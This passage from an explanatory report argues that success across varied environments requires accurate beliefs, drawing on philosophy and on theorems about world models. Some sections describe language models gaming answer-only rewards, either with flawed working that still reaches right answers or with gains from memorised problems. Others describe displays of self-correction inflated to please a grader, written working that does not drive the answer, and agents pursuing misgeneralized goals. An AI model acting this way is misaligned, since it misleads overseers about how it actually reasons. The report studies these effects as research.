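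Other recent work uses curiosity to prepare agents for unfamiliar places. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) trains an agent on goals it sets for itself, without any reward from its designer, then evaluates it in separate environments. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MetaBFM, which uses curiosity to explore a new environment and forms an internal summary that helps it identify where it is, and reports that MetaBFM can also pursue rewards that were not part of its training. MetaBFM explores to learn about its surroundings and uses what it learns to pursue whatever goal it has, whereas the bird in the corridors searched more widely because of its taste for novelty but never learned how the worms moved.

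## Why success across environments calls for accurate beliefs

An agent that knows how worms move can use this knowledge to catch them, avoid them or keep them out of a garden, but a taste for novelty only helps it find them. The positive counterpart to Law's argument against fixed desires is that the more decisions a belief guides, and the more varied the environments, the fewer errors it can contain without doing harm. Philosophers first argued for this by comparing the losses from different mistakes, and computer scientists have since proved versions of it.

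### One belief, two decisions

The jumpy mouse does well with a belief that is usually false because only one decision depends on it. The philosopher Christopher Stephens discussed such cases in a 2001 paper, "When is it selectively advantageous to have true beliefs?". But an animal may use one belief in several decisions, and the mistake that does more harm in one may do less harm in another. Stephens concluded that natural selection favours reliable inference in a broad range of circumstances, though not in all.

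Suppose a hunter has to judge whether a mushroom is poisonous. She might eat it or rub it on her arrowheads before hunting a boar. The table shows how much she loses from each mistake.

| Mistake | When she decides whether to eat it | When she decides whether to hunt with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks a safe mushroom is poisonous | 1 (she misses a meal) | 20 (she meets a boar with harmless arrows) | 21 |
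| She thinks a poisonous mushroom is safe | 20 (she eats poison) | 1 (she misses a hunt) | 21 |

If she only ate mushrooms, she would do best to believe that one was poisonous whenever the chance was above 1/21, or about 5%. If she only hunted with them, she should believe it only when the chance was above 20/21, or about 95%. When both decisions depend on the same belief, the total losses from wrongly believing a mushroom is poisonous and wrongly believing it is safe are equal, so she should believe whatever is more probable.

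Suppose the chance that a mushroom is poisonous is 10%. If she believes it is poisonous, she loses 0.9 × 21, or 18.9, on average. If she believes it is safe, she loses 2.1 on average. But if she believes the chance is 10%, she can refuse both to eat the mushroom and to rely on it against a boar, and lose only 1. As with the animal that changed burrows too readily, different desires couldn't make up for a belief that is the same whether the chance is 10% or 99%.

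The argument works only if different mistakes are harmful in different decisions. If the hunter's second decision were whether to feed the mushroom to her child, a bias towards "poisonous" would help with both decisions. Nanay's exception for position and size fits this pattern, since the same belief about where an apple is guides reaching for it, stepping over it and throwing something at it. Schechter's point that people use the same rules of deduction for many subjects fits it too.

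Beliefs that are accurate in this sense can still often be false. *Hypotheses that attribute false beliefs* (2020) argues, much as Stich did, that organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than those that take none.

Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, sets out the philosopher Kim Sterelny's explanation of why one belief should serve several decisions. Sterelny starts with mechanisms that link a single cue to a single response, such as a cockroach running when it feels a gust of air. These mechanisms work where the cue is reliable, but predators can exploit them, as when they lure fireflies by copying the flashes of potential mates. Where single cues mislead, selection can favour animals that combine several. Reed warblers, for example, check an egg's size, colour, shape and time of arrival for signs that a cuckoo laid it. Selection can also favour animals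 that respond to the same information in different ways. An animal with both abilities has internal states that track the world but do not control any particular behaviour, and Sterelny calls these states belief-like.

Sterelny thinks desires had less reason to develop in this way, because the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other. In his view, many animals need only a built-in ranking of drives such as hunger and thirst. They would have fixed goals and increasingly flexible beliefs. Spurrett doubts that signals inside the body can be as trustworthy as Sterelny's view requires. Spurrett also suggests that an animal with belief-like states might gain from tracking how much different outcomes are worth to it.

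*The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010) objects that an animal with enough reflexes can behave just as flexibly as one with beliefs. On this view, beliefs and desires evolved because they do the same work more simply. For example, an animal with 20 cues for danger and 10 kinds of decision might need 200 reflexes. If all the cues feed into one estimate of the danger and all the decisions draw on it, 30 links are enough. This limits Stephens's argument, because a hunter with separate reflexes for eating and hunting could set each threshold separately and would have no shared belief to keep accurate. But somebody would have to set a new threshold for each new kind of decision, much as B needed a new wish for each new situation.

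### Does natural selection favour true perception?

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that evolution has shaped perception to be useful and that useful perception is almost never accurate. *Objects of consciousness* compares perception to the icons on a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon lets someone open a file, although the file is neither blue nor rectangular. Likewise, when an animal sees a lion, there is something in the world it should avoid, but that thing almost certainly does not resemble a lion. *Fusions of Consciousness* rejects the seemingly obvious view that perceiving the truth must make an organism fitter.

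One of the group's main arguments comes from a 2020 paper, "Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception". It compares two strategies for an animal that receives a signal from each of two places and has to choose one. With the "truth" strategy, the animal works out the most probable state of each place and picks the place whose most probable state would benefit it more. With the "fitness" strategy, it picks the place with the higher average benefit, given the signal. Hoffman and his colleagues give equal weight to all possible ways in which benefits and prior probabilities could depend on the state of the world. If the animal can have n different perceptions, the fitness strategy then does strictly better with a probability of at least

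(n − 3) / (n − 1)

which is about 78% for ten perceptions and 98% for a hundred.

The truth strategy is a weak competitor, though, because it ignores everything except the most probable state. An animal using it would eat a mushroom that had a 10% chance of being deadly. An animal that kept accurate probabilities for all the states could work out the average benefit of each place and would make the same choices as the fitness strategy. The theorem is therefore an argument against treating one's best guess as certain, and it gives no reason to think that accurate probabilities are a disadvantage.

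Hoffman's view is more persuasive for animals that can make only a few distinctions. Suppose an animal finds lumps of earth containing one, two, three or four units of salt, all equally common, and can see only two colours. It needs a moderate amount, so it gains 1 from eating a lump with two or three units and loses 1 from eating any other. If one colour means one or two units and the other means three or four, half the lumps of each colour are good, and the animal gains nothing on average. If one colour means two or three units and the other means one or four, the animal can't tell a little salt from a lot, but it can eat only the good lumps and gain an average of 0.5 for each lump it finds.

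Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, extend this point to structures such as the order of amounts from small to large. They prove that benefits hardly ever preserve such structures when there are many possible states. For example, there are 24 ways to assign four different benefits to four amounts of salt, and the benefit rises steadily with the amount in only one of them. With ten amounts, it does so in only one of about 3.6 million. But this count gives every conceivable pattern of benefits the same weight, just as Plantinga's argument counted conceivable hominids. Many actual benefits rise or fall steadily, such as the benefit of being further from a tiger.

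Marlene Berke and colleagues replied to Hoffman in 2022 with evolutionary simulations in which an animal's needs changed while its perception stayed the same. Their example was a stick, which someone may want to burn one day and fight with the next. The stick looks the same either way, so one way of seeing it has to serve both purposes. In their simulations, the difference between useful and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent needs grew.

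The animal that eats salt shows how this can happen. Suppose it sometimes has to stock up for a journey, and then gains 1 from lumps with three or four units and loses 1 from the others. The colours that suited its ordinary need are now useless, because half the lumps of each colour are good. To do as well as possible on both occasions, it must tell all four amounts apart, which takes four colours, even though each need alone required only two.

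Hoffman and Berke therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about whether the typical case is a single need that stays the same or many needs that share one way of perceiving. Berke's case is closer to that of an agent in varied environments. But part of Hoffman's comparison with icons still holds under her result. The animal has to tell the amounts of salt apart, but it can use any four colours to do so, in any order, as long as its desires suit them.

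Accuracy also matters only for features that affect what an agent does. In the simulations of *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, where communication was the agents' only task, agents benefited from accurately perceiving the relevant features of their environment. The paper also cites an experiment in which robots played a colour-naming game. The robots did better when they could adapt their colour categories to the game than when they kept their original ones.

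### World models that suit some goals

A world model can also be wrong in ways that do no harm to a particular goal. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much of a model has to be right. To evaluate an action a in a state s, an agent that plans ahead calculates

r(s, a) + γ × [the sum over next states s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)]

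The first term is the immediate reward. In the second, p is the probability of each next state, v is the value the agent assigns to that state, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. Grimm and colleagues call two models *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions v if this calculation gives the same results with both models.

Suppose a fisherman brings back no baskets of fish from a trip with probability 0.25, one basket with probability 0.5 and two with probability 0.25. He wrongly believes that he brings back exactly one from every trip. If each basket is worth 1 to him, he values a trip at 1, which is correct. He would also value it correctly if he believed that half of all trips brought back nothing and the other half two baskets. Any model in which no baskets and two baskets are equally likely will give him the right value.

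Suppose he also has to plan a feast, for which he needs two baskets from a single trip. The true chance of getting them is 0.25. His first model gives 0 and the other gives 0.5, so both are wrong. Only the true model gives the right answer to both questions.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Each added policy or value function either shrinks the set of adequate models or leaves it unchanged, and eventually only the true model remains. The true model is always in the set, so it is safe to use even when future goals are unknown.

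The goals must also differ enough. If the fisherman started valuing baskets at 2 each, any model that had been right before would still be right. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a model of what each action leads to contains 360 numbers that can vary freely. If the agent has k independent value functions and its policies cover all four actions, Grimm and colleagues' result implies that at most 400 − 40k of these numbers remain undetermined. That leaves at most 200 with five value functions and none with ten.

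The same work makes a case for false models. An agent with little memory may be unable to store the true one. If it uses the usual method of learning the model that best fits what it has seen, it may miss a simpler model that would have suited its goals perfectly. Grimm and colleagues argue that this helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by predicting only what it needed for planning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise criticises the usual methods because they may model irrelevant parts of the environment.

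Even an agent with one fixed goal may need to get a lot right, because the value of an outcome depends on what happens afterwards, and so the same goal can lead to many different value functions. Suppose the fisherman only wants to survive. While he can trade fish for other food, every basket is worth the same to him. If the market closes and he needs two baskets to last the week, one basket is nearly worthless. His goal is the same, but he now has to get right the part of the model that he could previously get wrong.

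### One goal in many environments

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent with a fixed goal always does well as its environment changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the environment. A *causal model* describes which things usually happen together and what would happen if someone intervened.

Suppose a carter chooses each morning between a low road and a high road. The low road is shorter, but it sometimes floods, and it crosses a sluice gate that slows him down when the gate is open. The table shows how much better the low road is for him.

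| | Road dry | Road flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Sluice closed | +4 | −6 |
| Sluice open | +2 | −8 |

He can't see the sluice or the low road from home. The sluice is open one morning in ten. The road floods with probability 0.6 when the sluice is open and 0.1 when it is closed, so it floods on 15% of mornings. On average, the low road is better by 4 − 2 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.15 = 2.3, and he takes it.

A second carter knows the same statistics but has the causes the wrong way round. He thinks the sluice opens because the road has flooded. On ordinary mornings this makes no difference, and he takes the low road too. One day a repairman forces the sluice open and tells both men. The first now expects a flood with probability 0.6, so he calculates that the low road is worse by 4 and takes the high road. The second sees no reason to change his estimate of 0.15, so he calculates that the low road is better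 by 0.5 and takes it.

Richens and Everitt's proof shows how someone could discover the true causes just by watching a carter who always chooses correctly. The observer sets up a lottery and tells him its terms. With probability q, she forces the sluice open and lets the road flood or stay dry as it naturally would. Otherwise, she closes the sluice and keeps the road dry. If f is the chance of a flood when someone forces the sluice open, the low road is better on average by

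q × (2 − 10f) + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − q × (2 + 10f)

She raises q from 0 and finds that the carter switches to the high road at q = 0.5. The two roads must be equally good at that point, so f is 0.6. A similar lottery with the sluice forced shut shows that the chance of a flood is then 0.1. She can also leave the sluice alone and either flood the road or keep it dry herself. The carter's choices then show that the sluice is open with probability 0.1 in both cases. His choices between two roads have therefore shown her that the sluice affects the road and that the road does not affect the sluice.

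Richens and Everitt prove a general theorem that holds for almost every decision problem of this kind. If an agent always makes the best choice under every mixture of interventions on the environment, its choices determine which variables cause which and with what probabilities. This covers every variable that influences the benefit, including those the agent never observes. They also prove the converse, that a correct causal model is enough to find the best choice under any such mixture.

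They assume that the agent's utility function is known and do not discuss compensating goals. But their lotteries show why such goals would fail here, at least for a carter who believes what the observer tells him. (This argument is original to this report.) Suppose the observer sets the state of both the sluice and the road, so that the carter's beliefs about causes make no difference. She offers a lottery between a closed sluice with a dry road, which is worth +4, and an open sluice with a flooded road, which is worth −8. His choice of road should change when the probability of the first outcome reaches 2/3. It will change there only if he dislikes the second outcome exactly twice as much as he likes the first. Similar lotteries require all four of his values to be proportional to the true benefits, so his goals can't be distorted to make up for a false belief about the sluice.

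For example, suppose the second carter dreads floods so much that he counts each one as 40 instead of 10. When the repairman forces the sluice open, the carter values the low road at 2 − 40 × 0.15 = −4 and correctly avoids it. But on an ordinary morning he values it at 4 − 0.2 − 6 = −2.2, so he still avoids it, even though the low road is then better by 2.3.

The theorem still holds when fixed goals can undo an error everywhere, as they can with exact reversal. A carter who reversed everything, including what the observer told him, and whose values were also reversed, would pass all her tests, and she could still recover the true model from his choices. The theorem therefore applies to his beliefs and goals taken together, and does not show that his beliefs alone are accurate.

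Real agents make mistakes, so suppose the carter's choices can be up to 0.4 worse than the best choice on average. He might then switch at any q between 0.45 and 0.55, and the observer could say only that f was between about 0.53 and 0.69. If this permitted loss were only 0.04, she could narrow the range to between 0.59 and 0.61. Richens and Everitt prove that when the permitted loss is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. As the permitted loss grows, weak causes are the first to become undetectable. At 0.4, the observer couldn't distinguish a sluice that had no effect from one that raised the chance of a flood from 10% to 12%.

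The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that coped with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model. They also assume that someone tells the agent what has changed. This makes the result stronger, since an agent that had to find out for itself would need at least as much knowledge. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision can't affect the environment. The carter's choice of road doesn't alter the river, but most of what animals and robots do changes their surroundings. Richens and Everitt think the proof can be extended to such cases.

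They exclude problems in which one choice is best whatever happens and the agent therefore needs no beliefs. The word "almost" in the theorem covers rarer exceptions. For instance, a variable might affect how much the benefit varies without changing its average, and an agent that maximises the average can safely ignore that variable.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn the question round and consider an agent that can pursue many goals in an environment that doesn't change. The environment has a limited number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Somebody gives the agent a goal made up of steps in a fixed order, such as going to a door, opening it and coming back, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the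 agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine P, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives some values of this limit.

| Longest goal (n) | Permitted shortfall (δ) | Error if P is 0.5 | Error if P is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
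| 11 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.045 |

An agent that does poorly can still reveal a good model if its goals are long enough, but the limit on the model's error is loose for rare events. With goals of 101 steps and a shortfall of 0.1, the probability of an event that happens 1% of the time could be estimated at zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent may never have to learn about some improbable transitions. These events can be the ones that matter most to an animal. The theorem doesn't cover fatal events, because a dead animal can't return to its earlier state.

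The proof again relies on the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent can press a left-hand button and then try to get the door to open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a right-hand button and try to get it to open more than k times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, and of at most three, 65%. An agent that always chooses correctly therefore presses the right-hand button when k is 2 and the left-hand one when k is 3. From this switch alone, an observer can tell that the door opens on between 26% and 36% of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range. If δ were 0.5, the agent might switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the observer would learn less.

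By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action even if its choices put no useful limit on these probabilities. This fits the success of the jumpy mouse and the creature that eats whatever is red and round, since each takes a single action without planning beyond it.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records for some agents than for others. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models recovered from their choices were still fairly accurate on average, and the error fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

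Coping with new environments requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can handle every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. The second carter could likewise predict ordinary mornings perfectly while mistaking effects for causes. So the 2024 theorem is more relevant to the question of fixed goals in varied environments, and its conclusion is stronger.

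Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random. In this version, δ must be below 0.5, because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two alternative sequences, are enough for agents whose choices are not random.

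Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't see everything, but finds this part somewhat counterintuitive. The goals refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent may achieve one without realising it. After its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if speed mattered, as it does for an animal that has to find food before winter.

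*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) more realistically requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, but its guarantee is weaker. In the 2025 theorem, the error shrinks towards zero as goals get longer, even for an agent that often fails, whereas Nayebi's guaranteed limit on the average error never falls below the agent's average shortfall, however long the goals are. An agent with a 5% shortfall may therefore be completely wrong about a few facts, with its failures concentrated there.

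Nayebi also considers agents that can't see everything, and tests them by having them bet on what they will observe. An agent that bets well must remember enough to tell apart histories that lead to clearly different futures. The bird that kept returning to an empty corridor lacked this kind of memory.

### Choosing well without reasoning well

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, cites the 2025 theorem as showing that general-purpose agents need world models. In the theorem, though, having a world model means only that someone who knew all the agent's choices could work one out. Richens and colleagues say they prove that such a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

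An agent could meet the theorem's conditions without reasoning at all. Suppose its designer stored the best action for every goal and every history in a table. An observer could use the table to work out the probability that the door opens, although the agent never infers anything. A less extreme agent might affirm the consequent but remember so many exceptions that it never acted on a false conclusion. The theorems therefore support Law's claim that success in varied conditions depends on being accurate about the world, but they don't show that this accuracy must come from valid inference. The table would be impossibly large for an evolved creature or a trained machine, so reliable rules are the likelier explanation of its success.

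Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states its goals never test. A carter who has coped with every change to the sluice and the road may know nothing about landslides on the hill above them. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, so if the door's hinges rust, the agent's earlier success is no evidence that it knows how often the door now opens.

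Accurate knowledge also doesn't make an agent's goals any better. In the 2025 theorem, someone else supplies the goals, and the agent has to be good at all of them, including harmful ones. Richens and Everitt prove that the same causal model is enough to find the best choice for any goal that depends on the variables in it. A thief who wanted the carter's load to end up in the river would need to know exactly what the carter knows about the sluice.

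## What follows for building reasoning systems

A designer who rewards an agent only for good results may get an agent that reasons well, or one whose mistakes happen to cancel on the problems it practised. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face this problem. They often use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model writes out its working and then an answer, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The working doesn't affect the reward, so a solution with two errors that cancel gets the same reward as a sound one.

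### Does rewarding answers improve reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it does. In the kind of training they study, the model writes many solutions to each problem. A solution becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a share p of the solutions have sound working, which leads to the right answer with probability α, and the rest have flawed working, which leads to it with probability β. The average reward is

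μ = pα + (1 − p)β

Solutions with sound working therefore score (1 − p)(α − β) above the average, and those with flawed working score p(α − β) below it. As long as α is greater than β, training makes sound working more common. For example, if a fifth of the solutions are sound (p = 0.2), α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the average is 0.42. Solutions with sound working then score 0.48 above the average, and those with flawed working score 0.12 below it.

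But β is an average over many flawed methods. Suppose one of them gives the right answer to 95% of the training problems. It scores 0.53 above the average, so training strengthens it even more than it strengthens sound working.

The man who infers rain from a wet street is in a similar position. In the town where the lorry seldom comes, someone using Bayes' theorem would make the same bets as he does and earn the same reward. Their bets would differ only in the town where it comes often. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce a bias that happens to produce right answers. Their theorem covers only the training problems, so it doesn't guarantee that the improvement carries over to others.

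Wen and colleagues tested the claim on contest mathematics, comparing the model Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on right answers. Earlier work had found that the original model catches up if both get enough attempts at each problem and one right answer counts as success. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's successes were lucky. Every answer in the AIME, an American contest, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one.

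They therefore had another model check the working, and counted a success only if both the working and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 contests for up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a set that included many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and examined the model as it trained. After 180 steps, it answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On harder questions too, correct answers increased faster than sound reasoning. Rewarding correct answers apparently improved the model's reasoning but put little pressure on it to remove the errors that remained once its answers were right.

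### Gains from random rewards

A model's score can rise a lot even when the reward contains no information about what is right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on 500 math problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
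| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss can't have taught the model any mathematics. Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened the model's existing habit of writing its working as a computer program, which it could not run. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with a program were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without one. If those accuracy rates had stayed the same, writing a program every time would have added only 11.5 percentage points, so the habit can explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

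Researchers disagree about the rest. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to a training step that limits how far each update can change the model and tends to amplify whatever the model already did often. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies the limiting step, and argues that its own training data did not overlap with what Qwen2.5-Math had seen. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object more generally that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat an untrained model that has a few worked examples in its instructions.

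Two of Shao and colleagues' results limit what one can conclude from the table. The random and wrong rewards mostly failed to help models from two other families, Llama3 and OLMo2, and sometimes made them worse. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were newer than any of the models, rewarding right answers worked clearly better, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. So a rise in one model's score on familiar problems is poor evidence that it has learned to reason soundly.

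### Checking the steps

A more direct approach is to grade each step. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 solutions from the model Qwen3-8B and had another model judge every step. Of the 388 solutions that reached the right answer, 194 contained at least one wrong step. Rewarding only the final answer would have reinforced the 18.2% of steps that were wrong in the correct solutions and discouraged the 49.9% that were right in the incorrect ones.

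Xie and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for the answer plus a separate reward for each step, based on a checklist for that problem. Its average accuracy on six sets of problems was 72.5%, compared with 69.0% when they combined the checklist into one score for the whole solution and 67.3% with a leading method that rewards answers. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the model trained on steps solved 14 without a wrong step, compared with 10 for the model trained on whole solutions. This sample is small, and a model judged the solutions.

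Rewards for reasoning can also change how a model writes without making it reason better. The single checklist score favoured visible effort such as rechecking, and the average number of self-correcting phrases in a solution rose from 0.9 to 25.4. With separate rewards for each step, it rose to 14.8. Xie and colleagues report endless self-correction in 48.1% of solutions with the checklist score and 26.5% with step rewards. However, the untrained model had the same problem in 56.8% of its solutions, by the same criteria, so the checklist can't be the only cause.

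A series of good steps may not make a good argument. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared rewards on a very small model. When rewarded only for its steps, the model often wrote long chains that were plausible line by line but contradicted themselves. It made derivation and arithmetic errors when rewarded only for its answer. Combining the two rewards led to fewer catastrophic errors.

The judges make a similar mistake. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof about sharing cupcakes that applied a valid theorem to a wrongly defined problem, which made the rest of the proof worthless. A model grading it added up points for the separate parts and missed this. Asking the model again didn't help, because its grades were all close together. Averaging or voting removes errors that vary between attempts, but not an error the judge makes every time.

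A model may not use its written working to reach its answer, so even a perfect judge of the written steps might be judging the wrong thing. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut the working short at different points and checked how much this changed the model's answer. They also gave a second model the working without the answer, and checked whether it reached the same conclusion with and without the question.

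In one study, a small model was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only for right answers. On 19 of them, the model's written working came to affect its answer less, and on 17 the working became less sufficient for a second model to reach the answer. Where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without any working did about as well. In such cases, a faulty step doesn't explain a wrong answer, and sound steps are no evidence that the model reasoned soundly.

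### A penalty for wrong answers

Fixed goals can do more for an agent that often doesn't know the answer, provided it knows how uncertain it is. Many tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing a confidence threshold t and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that thinks its answer is right with probability c then expects

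c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is more than nothing only when c is above t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. At a confidence of 0.8, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and at 0.7 it is worth −0.2. The same rule works for every subject in which the model's confidence is accurate, even if it knows little about the subject. If it is right about medieval law only 40% of the time and its confidence reflects this, it will answer "I don't know". Such a model still reasons reliably in the sense used here, because its probabilities are accurate. The penalty therefore reduces the harm from ignorance but doesn't compensate for unreliable reasoning.

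Now suppose the model answers questions on a new subject, where it is 90% confident of answers that are right only 60% of the time. Its confidence implies an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per answer, but the actual average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it would do better not to answer.

A compensating goal could stop these answers. If the designer raised the penalty to 19, the model would answer only when it was more than 95% confident. But it would also withhold answers in its old subject, where its confidence is accurate, that were 90% likely to be right and worth 0.6 points each on average under the original scoring. One penalty can't suit both subjects, just as one level of fear of predators couldn't suit both of the animal's homes.

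### Can an agent check its own rule?

A designer might instead give an agent the fixed goal of checking its own reasoning and keeping only the methods that work. Whether this succeeds depends on how the agent checks. Suppose hominid B forecasts the weather for a month by both induction and counter-induction, and induction is right on 27 days and counter-induction on 3. When he uses this record to choose between them, he reasons counter-inductively, so he expects the method that has nearly always failed to start succeeding. He chooses counter-induction, and each further failure makes him more confident in it.

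Giving a counter-inductive reasoner the reversed goal of using the worse method doesn't make him settle on induction. He will switch to induction because he expects it to fail. At his next review, he will reason inductively and correctly expect counter-induction to be worse, so he will switch back. He will keep alternating between the two, whereas with the ordinary goal of using the better method he would never leave counter-induction. A designer could make him want to reason inductively for its own sake, but the designer would then have chosen the rule for him.

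Agents with milder faults can correct themselves if their actions produce evidence against their beliefs. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an invented tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, and because nobody skips the ritual, nobody sees evidence against the belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the action that seems best leads only to observations that leave the agent's beliefs unchanged.

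They contrast the tribe with a colonial governor who offers a bounty for dead cobras to reduce the cobra population. People start breeding cobras to collect the bounty, some escape, and the population grows. The governor sees that he was wrong and withdraws the offer. He and the tribe are both mistaken about causes, but only his mistake leads him to do something that exposes it.

Goals can therefore affect whether an agent discovers an error. If the tribe minded getting up early more than it minded darkness, it would stay in bed one morning and learn the truth. Halpern and colleagues also consider agents that suspect their beliefs are incomplete and value being surprised. In their example, a day with the ritual is worth 9 to the tribe, and a day without ritual or sun is worth 0. Suppose each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, so that performing the ritual for ever is worth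 90. If the tribe thinks there is a 10% chance that skipping it once will lead to a surprise, it will skip it only if a surprise is worth more than 171, because

0.1 × 171 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 90) = 90

Such a strong preference for surprise would help the tribe, much as a preference for novelty helped the simulated bird, but it would be disastrous for villagers whose daily ritual was to close a floodgate.

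Surprise also helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. Halpern and colleagues assume that the governor adopts the true explanation once his own has failed. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions that each succeed half the time. It considers only two theories. One gives the first action a 75% chance of success and the second 50%, and the other theory reverses these numbers. Whichever action the agent takes, it eventually concludes that the other is better, so it keeps switching forever. The agent has the right goal and updates its beliefs correctly, but it fails because neither theory is true.

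An agent that can rewrite its own program may even make itself worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculate how much value it could lose in the worst case. Suppose it can gain at most 1 per step and each later step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, so that the most it can gain is 100. If its choices may fall short of the best by 0.01, its possible loss from step t onwards is

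0.01 / 0.99ᵗ⁻¹

up to that limit of 100. This is about 0.03 at step 101, 1 at step 459, and everything by about step 918. The loss can grow because harm in the distant future counts for very little today, so a change that seems only slightly bad now may be ruinous later.

Tětek and colleagues find that the possible loss doesn't grow in this way if the agent's only flaw is inaccurate beliefs and it always makes the best choice according to them. Such an agent won't change itself in ways it believes are harmful. But its losses can be severe from the start. With an error of 0.01 in its beliefs, their formula allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100. These are worst cases, which assume that the agent can change itself however it likes and that nobody can correct it. An agent reviewing its own program with an unreliable rule could have both problems, since the rule might give it false beliefs and lead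 it to choose badly among possible changes.

### Wrong goals and wrong inferences

When a trained agent does badly in a new environment, its goal may be at fault rather than its reasoning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped skilfully over the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

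In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing reward. The agent kept its abilities in the new environment but pursued a goal that had matched the designer's objective only during training.

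The agent may also run to the right because it wants the coin but believes that coins are always at the right-hand end. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is correct. But if the agent can still learn, one can test it by placing coins in the middle of several levels. After finding them, an agent that wanted coins would start looking there, while one that wanted to reach the end would keep running to the right.

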